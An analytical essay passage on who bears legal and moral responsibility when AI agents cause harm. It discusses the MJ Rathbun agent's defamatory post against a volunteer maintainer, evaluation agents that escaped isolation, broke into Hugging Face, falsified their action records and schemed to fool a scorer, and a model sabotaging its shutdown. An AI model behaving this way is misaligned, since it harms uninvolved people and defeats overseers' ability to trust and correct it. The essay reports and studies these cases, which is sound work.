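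The proposals could lead to different results in a copyright case. Suppose the shop tells its agent to improve the lamp listings, and the agent gets past a download block and copies ten photographs from a rival. American law doesn't require intent for infringement, but wilful infringement can raise the damages to as much as $150,000 per work, or $1.5 million for the ten. Gervais and Nay's approach would treat the agent's initiative and persistence as reasons to call the copying wilful. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether people at the shop acted reasonably in designing and using the system. Their approach seems fairer if the extra damages are meant to punish a decision to infringe, because nobody at the shop made one.

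### Legal duties for the agent itself

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and require developers to design agents that obey them, at least where the stakes are high. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning something that can act and has duties, whether or not it has rights. The law already does the reverse for young children, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the historical precedent for duties without rights, and reject it as a model.

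They accept that people should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They are mainly concerned about future agents as capable as human experts, especially in government, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. An agent built only for loyalty would carry out an illegal order that a human employee might refuse.

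One objection is that this treats software too much like a person, since many legal duties refer to intent or knowledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that many of the mental states that matter in law can be understood functionally, citing Bratman's account of intention as a plan that guides action. They also think the practical question is which method of attributing mental states would best protect people. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever was in the text it received. It could also weigh that text together with the agent's instructions, its recorded reasoning and research on its internal workings.

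Treating an agent as knowing everything in its input is simple but sometimes misleading. An agent might receive 300 pages of shop records and generate an answer that takes no account of page 212. The law treats companies as aware of what is in their records, so the rule may be fair when a court is deciding who should bear a loss, but a fact's presence in the input is poor evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

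Their last answer is that lawmakers could write versions of existing offences that leave out mental states, such as a "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to mark the new version. If the refund agent told a customer that her money was on its way while the payment service was down, a court would ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm. This is the most practical of their answers because developers could test for the behaviour before release. The agent couldn't pay a fine, though, so enforcement would still depend on the people who built or used it.

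### Reading human fault from the machine

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, leave all the duties with people and use how an AI system works as evidence about those people. The goals the system was built to pursue are evidence of what its makers intended, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

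For example, if developers reward a system for getting around copyright protection, a court could infer that they wanted it to infringe. If they give it the goal of maximising engagement whatever the consequences, that might indicate recklessness or negligence instead. If the system rated a step as risky in its own logs, the developers would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

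Mukherjee and Chang assess care using a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose Y expects one break-in a year, costing $2 million, and could halve the expected number of break-ins by spending $100,000 on software that makes the agent wait for approval. The software would avoid an expected loss of $1 million for a tenth of that amount, so leaving it out would be careless.

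The evidence of care is likely to be more useful than the evidence of intent. An instruction to resolve the complaint is consistent with both versions of the refund agent, so a court would also need evidence of how the agent behaves. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers may be answerable for knowledge contained in a model's training data. That data can include accounts of almost every known kind of accident and crime, so the rule could make nearly any harm foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave its limits to the courts. Companies may also log fewer warnings to avoid creating evidence against themselves. Gervais and Nay's suggestion about defendants that can't explain their systems would give companies a reason to keep the logs.

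### Whom to punish

Criminal guilt is the hardest case for a functional theory of intent because a conviction usually means blaming someone and may send that person to prison, whereas a court can order a business to pay compensation without deciding that anyone there deserves blame. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court held that theft of government property requires guilty intent, although it accepted that juries normally have to infer intent from the circumstances.

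If Alice had told her assistant to break into the server, she would be the obvious person to charge. The law has long punished people who commit crimes through someone who can't be guilty, such as a young child, and an AI agent could be her instrument in the same way. In the actual case, though, nobody wanted a break-in, including Alice, who wanted a place in a class.

Convicting the agent would achieve little. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. In response, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity that has no money to lose and no body to lock up. Corporations have no bodies either, but fines cost their owners money, and managers can change how corporations work. Gervais and Nay also reject machine guilt, partly because the same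 agent could reappear in another form.

It would also be unfair to attribute the agent's apparent purpose to an employee at Y who knew nothing about the break-in. Ayres and Balkin's approach, which replaces purpose with reasonableness, could turn carelessness into a serious crime here, and they work it out only for defamation and copyright.

Gervais and Nay turn to recklessness, which the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This moves the inquiry from the break-in to the earlier decision to deploy the agent. Suppose Y's testers find in March that the agent skips approvals in 6 of 200 runs, and a manager who has read their report releases the agent unchanged in April. If the agent breaks into Z's server in June, a prosecutor could argue that the manager knew about the risk and went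 ahead anyway. If she hadn't known but should have, she was at most negligent. If she had cancelled the tests to avoid finding out, a court might treat her as having known.

According to Gervais and Nay, experiments like theirs make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. This is partly true, but an agent that works around a missing file hasn't shown that it would commit a crime. Published research is better evidence of negligence, which depends on what a reasonable company should have known. Recklessness depends on what this manager actually knew, and the March report is much stronger evidence of that.

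Recklessness is also sufficient only for some offences. The main American statute on computer intrusion requires intentional access, so the manager's recklessness about approvals might not be enough. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislators could create endangerment offences for releasing inadequately controlled agents into high-risk settings, even if no harm followed. They want such offences to be narrow, because broad ones would deter useful products, and they regard criminal law as a last resort.

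An endangerment charge can still reach the wrong person. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Mukherjee and Chang report that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed the crash on her being distracted and failing to watch the road, but she hadn't designed the system or decided to test it on public roads. Alice could be in a similar position if an endangerment law covered everyone who used an agent. Gervais and Nay focus on deployment, which would shift attention to the manager at Y.

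Even then, a court would have to decide whether the risk was substantial. If one break-in a year is expected among Y's 500,000 customers, each customer's annual risk is 1 in 500,000, but the chance of at least one break-in among all of them that year is about 63% if break-ins are independent. A manager may know that a break-in is likely without expecting any particular booking to lead to one, much as a carmaker knows that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes. The law tolerates many such risks when the benefits are large and the precautions expensive. Y's risk would be harder to justify if the manager could have prevented most of the break-ins by making the agent wait until Alice woke up.

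## An agent that attacked a volunteer's reputation: who can be blamed

In the invented case of Alice, Company Y and its manager, a claimant at least knows whom to sue. In February 2026 an AI agent attacked a real person's reputation, and for six days nobody came forward as the person running it.

### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, says that an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on a personal computer. Matplotlib requires new code to come with a human who can show that they understand it, so Shambaugh closed the request. He had also reserved the task for beginners, and he says that writing it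 up took him longer than making the change himself would have.

The agent then looked him up online and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice against AI and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". The post included some made-up details. Willison (2026) noted that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

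About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented.

### What rests on the operator's word

Anyone can read the code request, the posts and the agent's comments on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Shambaugh also collected the account's activity data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in. He calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out an instruction from the operator, which could have been sent in a few seconds. When Schneier (2026) shared the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader similarly objected that nobody can call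 the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Most of what is known about the agent's supervision comes from its operator, who came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces. The operator described a social experiment in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, though one clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. No outsider has seen the messages between the operator and the agent.

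The operator also released the agent's "soul document", a plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. This one described a "scientific programming God" that had strong opinions and shouldn't stand down when it was right. It also contained instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, with everything else fair game. A post on the agent's blog contains the same text without the last few lines, but the operator could upload to that blog, so the match isn't independent confirmation. OpenClaw agents can also edit the file themselves, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about not standing down was added.

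Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The operator could still be to blame in the first case, since it includes the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file and then paid little attention to what followed.

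### What "malicious" could mean

Schneier's title and Shambaugh's posts both use the word "malicious". Security engineers call a computer virus malicious without implying that the virus itself has ill will, because the ill will belongs to whoever wrote it. If the operator ordered the attack, then the operator was malicious in the ordinary sense of the word.

If nobody ordered it, the word can only describe what the agent was pursuing. Damaging Shambaugh's reputation may have been the goal or a way to get the code accepted. To help tell which, an experimenter could apply Ward and colleagues' test by rerunning the episode and having another maintainer accept the code just before the agent was due to publish its post. The agent would still publish only if it was retaliating or imitating the indignant posts in its training text. But the operator had switched between models from several companies,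 so the experimenter might not know which one to test.

The answer would change little of what Shambaugh is owed. He needed someone to correct the false claims, take down the post, explain what had happened and make sure the agent stopped. He would be owed all of that even if the agent had confused him with someone else named Scott.

Malice matters more to what Shambaugh had reason to fear. He writes that he had already recognised that an AI agent wrote the rant, so he knew it wasn't the work of an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. An operator who had ordered the attack would also owe him more than one who had been careless, and a court might award higher damages.

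Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether such attacks come from bad actors or from badly supervised agents. He is probably right as far as the next target is concerned, who has to deal with the same post either way. One of his readers replied that it matters a lot who did it, because blurring the distinction lets people pass off deliberate misconduct as an innocent software error.

### Causing, answering and deserving blame

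The false quotations in Ars Technica illustrate three meanings of "responsible". An AI tool produced the quotations, so it was a cause of the harm. Ars Technica was answerable for them, and it withdrew the article and admitted what had happened. Its senior AI reporter apologised and accepted the blame. Nobody needed an apology from the tool. Shambaugh, who was also the victim here, calls this an example of accountability working.

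MJ Rathbun's output caused the other harm. The operator was answerable for what the agent did because they had set it running and could stop it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on what they knew and could have expected. The operator has given an explanation but has faced few consequences because they have stayed anonymous.

### The responsibility gap

In an article of 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. He called this the responsibility gap. His argument goes roughly as follows:

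1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change that.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If a lift falls because of a badly designed brake, the manufacturer is responsible. If the building's owner ignored the weight limit, the owner is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use. The manufacturer can't predict the new rules, and the operator may be unable to find out what they are.
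4. For some of what the machine does, then, neither of them has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. An agent that can rewrite its own personality file seems to be just the kind of machine he had in mind.

The usual reply is that people remain responsible for earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time he hits someone, but people blame him for drinking when he knew he would drive. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent a blog, let it publish without review and told it not to ask. The operator only needed to foresee that an agent told to hold strong opinions and publish often might write something false about a real person, not that it would write this particular post. Holding its posts until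 someone had read them would have taken very little effort.

A comment from the agent's own account defended the operator on the grounds that an employer can warn or dismiss a worker, while an operator can only add a note to an autonomous agent's prompt. But the operator could also have taken away the agent's access to the blog or switched it off. Instead, on hearing about the angry reaction, the operator wrote "you should act more professional" and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent's GitHub account became inactive only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

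However, an operator's earlier choices don't fully explain what they are responsible for. OpenClaw runs on hundreds of thousands of computers. If a thousand operators were equally careless and only one of their agents attacked anybody, that operator doesn't seem to deserve much more blame than the other 999. But only that operator has a post to take down and a victim to compensate. If a careful operator had required approval for every post, and the agent had got around the check in a way nobody could have foreseen, the operator might deserve no blame. That would leave a real gap in blame, although the operator could still be answerable for putting things right.

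Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, gives the harder example of the stock market's 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs interacted in ways that no human had intended or predicted. It is hard to trace that harm to one person's choice to deploy one program. Brensing argues that as systems become more autonomous, their owners' responsibility becomes merely formal, because the owners aren't really making the decisions. That doesn't excuse MJ Rathbun's operator, who could have made the decisions and chose not to.

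### Blaming the agent as an excuse

Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by a bioethicist who also works in neurological intensive care, gives the harshest criticism of blaming the agent. It warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people escape responsibility by saying that the system did it. The operator's statement comes close to this: "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided".

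The bioethicist borrows from medical ethics the idea that a doctor who has to choose between two bad options may choose correctly and still feel that she owes the patient's family something. Somebody has to deal with what is still owed after a decision. An AI agent can generate reasons and simulate regret, but on this view it can't bear a punishment, repair the damage or genuinely ask for forgiveness. MJ Rathbun's apology illustrates the problem, since the post it apologised for stayed up.

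The bioethicist would instead require a publicly named person to authorise a limited range of acts. That person would have an absolute right to stop the agent and a duty to answer for it even when it exceeded its limits. For MJ Rathbun, the limits might have allowed comments about code and ruled out posts about named people. Anyone the agent attacked would have known whom to call. But a company could give this role to a junior employee with no real power over the system, who would be in much the same position as the safety driver in the Uber crash. The proposal requires the person's authority to be real, and a regulator would need to check that it was.

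But blaming an agent doesn't logically excuse anyone else. If two people rob a shop together, each can deserve full blame. The danger is that, in practice, operators may use the agent to launder their own responsibility. It is a convenient culprit because it can't argue back and the operator loses nothing by blaming it.

### If an organisation can be responsible

People also blame organisations, which have no feelings of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations really are agents, and that an organisation's judgement doesn't always reduce to its members' judgements.

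Suppose three editors agree to publish an accusation only if it is both true and in the public interest. The first thinks it is both. The second thinks it is true but not in the public interest, and the third thinks it is in the public interest but not true. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, and the newspaper publishes even though two of the three editors believe it shouldn't. Asking each editor's opinion therefore won't show who decided to publish.

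List and Pettit say that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that could be right or wrong, can understand and get evidence about what makes the options right or wrong, and controls which one it takes. An organisation can meet these three conditions through its rules and procedures. In a 2021 article, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively concluded that AI systems might one day meet them too. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

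MJ Rathbun faced such a choice. Its posts were full of moral words like "prejudice", but using them doesn't show that an agent can recognise a moral reason and act on it. A better test would be to show it, before it published, that the task was for beginners and that some of its claims were false. If it dropped the attack for those reasons and wrote it when they were absent, it would show some sensitivity to moral reasons. The apology is weak evidence of that sensitivity, partly because the agent might have been following the operator's message about being more professional.

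List and Pettit also worry that if nobody could hold companies responsible, individuals would have an incentive to do harm through a company and then blame one another. Their remedy is to hold the company responsible as well, but this remedy is weaker for an AI agent. MJ Rathbun had no assets to pay a fine with, as far as anyone knows, and its operator could have abandoned it without losing anything.

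### Personhood as a legal tool

Some writers would give AI systems assets and standing in court without deciding whether they can deserve blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines an AI modelled on a dead person and serving as executor of that person's will. It says that accountability depends on whether the AI is a good executor, not on whether it can intend or suffer. This seems right about much of an executor's work, such as paying the correct heirs. It is less convincing if money goes missing, because the heirs would treat an arithmetic error very differently from a pattern of diverting funds, even if both cost them the same amount.

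Brensing, an independent researcher at the AGI Rights Project, separates moral status (what people owe to a being) from legal agency (how the law assigns rights, duties and liability). Companies have legal agency without moral status, while most legal systems deny legal agency to animals that may have moral status. Brensing therefore thinks the law can give AI systems limited personhood without taking a view on whether they are conscious. Gervais and Nay similarly separate legal status from attribution.

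Under the proposed structure, an AI system would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose. A holding company under human control would own that company, bear ultimate liability and be able to reverse the arrangement. Brensing says a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development, so there are no results yet. Someone like Shambaugh would then have a registered company to sue, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous has good reason not to register one.

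The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for evading responsibility and committing crimes. Brensing replies that laws requiring companies to report their real owners have partly addressed this, citing a 2021 American statute among others. But the US Treasury now exempts companies created in the United States from reporting, so the American statute now gives that reply little support.

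### Which agent was it?

All these proposals require someone to work out which system acted and who was behind it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, introduce the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection, and it isn't clear how many AI agents took part.

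Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each thing an AI does to a human principal, much as banks must connect accounts to customers under money-laundering rules. Without it, a court can't begin to ask whether anyone was negligent. MJ Rathbun had almost no thin identity, so Shambaugh had to ask anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post it on one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name. He also found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

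Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with reasonably coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity because human principals often can't predict or monitor what their agents do. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Punishing only Wal-Mart would make little sense, since the employee knew about the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. An AI agent that pursues goals might also avoid harmful acts if a penalty would get in the way of those goals. The agent doesn't have to be conscious for this argument to hold, but the penalties do have to affect its choices. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, though this doesn't show that a real lawsuit would deter an agent.

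Penalties also have to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins care only that at least one of them gets what she wants, punishing Anna still won't work, because Betty remains free to pursue their shared aim. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, which requires knowing how their goals are related.

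For AI, "the agent" could mean the underlying model, one running copy, one conversation or a whole group of copies. The choice may matter. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial runs, and models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said that the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. This reading is tentative, because the sentence about the only copy may have made the prompt sound more like a story in which a machine fights to survive.

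MJ Rathbun is a small case of the same problem. Its operator used several models, so the agent wasn't any one of them. The soul document could change, and other files served as the agent's memory between sessions. Punishing the GitHub account would achieve little if the operator could move the files to a new account the same day.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company owned by identified humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. To provide thin identity, each official act would need a digital certificate tied to the company, so that an outsider could trace the act to the owners. Thick identity would develop more gradually. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would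 waste their resources and fail. Those that survived should come to behave like single agents that respond to the threat of damages.

The prediction depends on AI managers having fairly stable goals, and nobody has shown that agents like MJ Rathbun do. A certificate, like Weinstock's dog tags, helps only where someone insists on seeing it. Readers of a blog post don't, and under the proposal an act without a certificate isn't legally the company's act. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. Shambaugh wants platforms to have a duty to enforce identification rules, and GitHub could in principle require a certificate before letting an agent open an account.

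MJ Rathbun's soul document is still public. If someone pasted it into a new copy of OpenClaw, with a different model and an empty memory, Arbel and colleagues would have to ask whether the new agent had the same goals as the old one. If the new agent attacked someone, that person would probably first ask who had pasted the document.

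## The Hugging Face intrusion: how investigators inferred the agents' motives

Independent investigators of a larger incident in July 2026 had much better evidence than anyone has about MJ Rathbun. They could read the records of more than a thousand agents, including the reasoning text the models generated between actions.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and files. About 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about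 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal answers, and that the agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task.

### Why stolen answers would have been little use

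Each task named a piece of software and one weakness in it. The agent had to use that weakness to retrieve the answer, a secret string. The test designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the named weakness can't be used to retrieve the string. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct string for any task without exploiting anything.

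The agents could have submitted the string they had calculated, but they had read the published paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated string would have earned a perfect score.

This mistake is some of the best evidence in the case. Any explanation of the agents' efforts has to include what they wrongly expected, because the way OpenAI really scored the test can't explain those efforts. Similarly, a wrong forecast explains why someone carries an umbrella on a dry day.

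The agents' behaviour is also evidence about motive, in the sense of functional intent. Ward and colleagues test for intent by checking whether a system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed. The agents carried on after they had the strings, which suggests that the strings weren't their goal. They might still have wanted worked solutions, meaning legitimate ways to use the named weakness, because these would have passed even the imagined check. But many had already concluded that their own task had no solution.

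### Evidence about motive

The investigators had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, and tag every reason that each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
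| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had nearly four reasons each on average, and the top two reasons were almost equally common. The conclusion about motive therefore depends heavily on how the AI models classified each agent's main reason. They chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records for some purpose other than finding a solution. If a detailed check moved 15 of the 100 agents from the larger group to the smaller one, the two groups would be about equal.

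The sample also consists of agents that joined once the attack was under way, and the agents that started it may have been different. The search for a way into Hugging Face began when one agent tried to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test.

The agents' actions help check the reasons they gave. In the day or so before the attack, most activity on the message board went into projects for deceiving or tampering with the evaluation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn what the scorer did. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to. Their willingness to give up their own chances suggests they wanted the information badly, but many expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they were giving up less than it seems. The agent with the large budget reasoned that its prospects were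 "maybe already near zero".

The agents' behaviour once the attack stopped looking useful would also help show their motives. One agent that had coordinated many of the others hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and assigned agents to look for one. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, as the investigators' account of the motive would predict. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget. The attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July, many of them at the same moment, probably because some outside process shut them down before they could show whether they would give up by themselves.

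Many agents never had a clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. They joined because they hoped to find something interesting to share. "They wanted to understand the scorer" therefore fairly describes the general direction of their work, but it makes the attack sound more carefully planned than it was.

### Evidence about knowledge

Showing what the agents knew takes less evidence than showing their motives, because a claim about motive is also a claim about what they would have done in other circumstances. To show knowledge, the investigators had to show that the agents had the relevant information and used it in their reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the named weakness. One agent reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another described the attack as "outside intended scope" and continued because "task impossible,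 peers doing it". The investigators found no agent that had concluded the test was meant to include breaking into Hugging Face. However, they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so it is safer to say that many agents recognised the limit than that all 700 did.

In a handful of cases an agent's behaviour changed, and these are the best evidence that the agents' remarks about ethics were connected to what they did. The remarks alone are weaker evidence, because a model trained on human writing might produce them whatever it does next. One agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the idea after one of them vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into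 giving access.

Such cases were rare. Most agents that mentioned the limit went past it, and their transcripts alone can't show whether mentioning it influenced their choice.

The agents' silence is weaker evidence. Only three to six of them considered alerting a person, and none did. Their records contain ordinary explanations, such as that reporting wasn't part of the task or that there was nobody to tell, whereas an employee who said nothing about a break-in would look guilty. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, treating it as an authority.

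### How far to trust the records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that the agent had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The true figure is probably higher, because their search missed some falsifications they knew about from other evidence, and a skilful forgery might leave no trace. The agents falsified the record of their actions, not their reasoning text, and a separate search found no agent trying to manipulate its reasoning. The falsifications therefore cast more doubt on what the agents did than on why they did it. By their own account, the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. They seldom mentioned hiding anything from people, although an altered record also misleads any person who reads it.

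Reasoning text can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe experiments in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only 20–30% of the time. Similarly, an agent might have joined the attack because others told it to, while its reasoning discussed the scorer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats such text as more reliable, because the models of 2025 had trouble carrying out complex plans without writing them down. If that still holds, the records are better evidence about the projects that lasted days than about a quick decision to join one.

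The investigators couldn't read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part. The investigators took some time to notice its mistakes, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol didn't plainly describe this as deceptive. A model with that bias could easily describe an attempt to cheat the scorer as an attempt to understand it. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them.

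OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These did not cover whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of these concerns how the main model was trained and used, which is relevant to explaining its behaviour. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls.

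The investigators had less reason to worry about missing data. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts for the last visit. When they picked 100 messages at random from the board, they could link 99 to an agent in their collection.

The investigators couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to infer the motive from what had already happened, and couldn't change one condition to see what the agents would do.

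### Chimpanzees and mental language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote their paper a year before the intrusion. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

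They argue that studies of scheming also rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions and a clear theory, and use mental language that their results don't justify. One study of models playing chess counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just have played badly.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case. Many of the earlier studies put a model in a fictional scenario that left it few options besides the bad one. OpenAI hadn't designed its test to lead agents to Hugging Face, and the break-in was real. One agent, in its reasoning, called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact", which is hard to read as role-play.

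Terrace's discovery about the trainers is more relevant, because the agents were constantly prompting one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board quickly joined the attack. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from the board as instructions. The investigators couldn't follow this up because it was outside their remit. The 700 agents also aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, since nearly all were copies of one model reading the same messages.

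Some of the investigators' mental terms are more useful than others. Saying that the agents "believed" a scorer would read their transcripts helps predict what they would try next, while saying that they expressed "great excitement" predicts little about what they would do. "Altruism" falls somewhere in between. Saying that agents reduced their own chances of passing to give others information supports the same predictions without suggesting affection. Summerfield and colleagues would probably accept this approach, since they object to mental terms only when the experiment can't support what the terms imply.

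*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises the harder problem that a model's beliefs may change with its prompt. In the paper, Google DeepMind researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this. They suggest that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying. When a model was given a more far-fetched role, such as a secret agent, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. The agents in the July test got their ideas about the scorer from a published paper and from one another, so another group might never form them. Even if the investigators are right about what these agents were pursuing, the same model might pursue something else in a different setting.

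The same paper takes the intentional stance and also recommends testing the resulting predictions in situations that differ slightly from the original. For example, a dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter can gather evidence about which explanation is right by watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical.

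An experimenter could do something similar with the agents, using a sealed copy of the test and some mock websites:

| Change | If they want to satisfy the scorer | If they want worked solutions | If they follow one another's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell them truthfully that only the string counts | They submit the string and stop | They stop too, unless they want to solve the task for its own sake | They do whatever the messages urge |
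| Put scoring notes on one mock site and solutions on another | They go for the notes | They go for the solutions | They go wherever the others are going |
| Remove the message board | They still look for information about scoring | They still look for solutions | They mostly keep to the task |

Any of these results could show that the investigators were wrong, so their claim is more than a figure of speech. The experiment would be difficult to run because the main model is unavailable and GPT-5.6 Sol might behave differently. A model might also recognise the set-up as artificial. When the Google DeepMind researchers asked Gemini who had probably written some invented scenarios, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

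### What the motive changes for the next test

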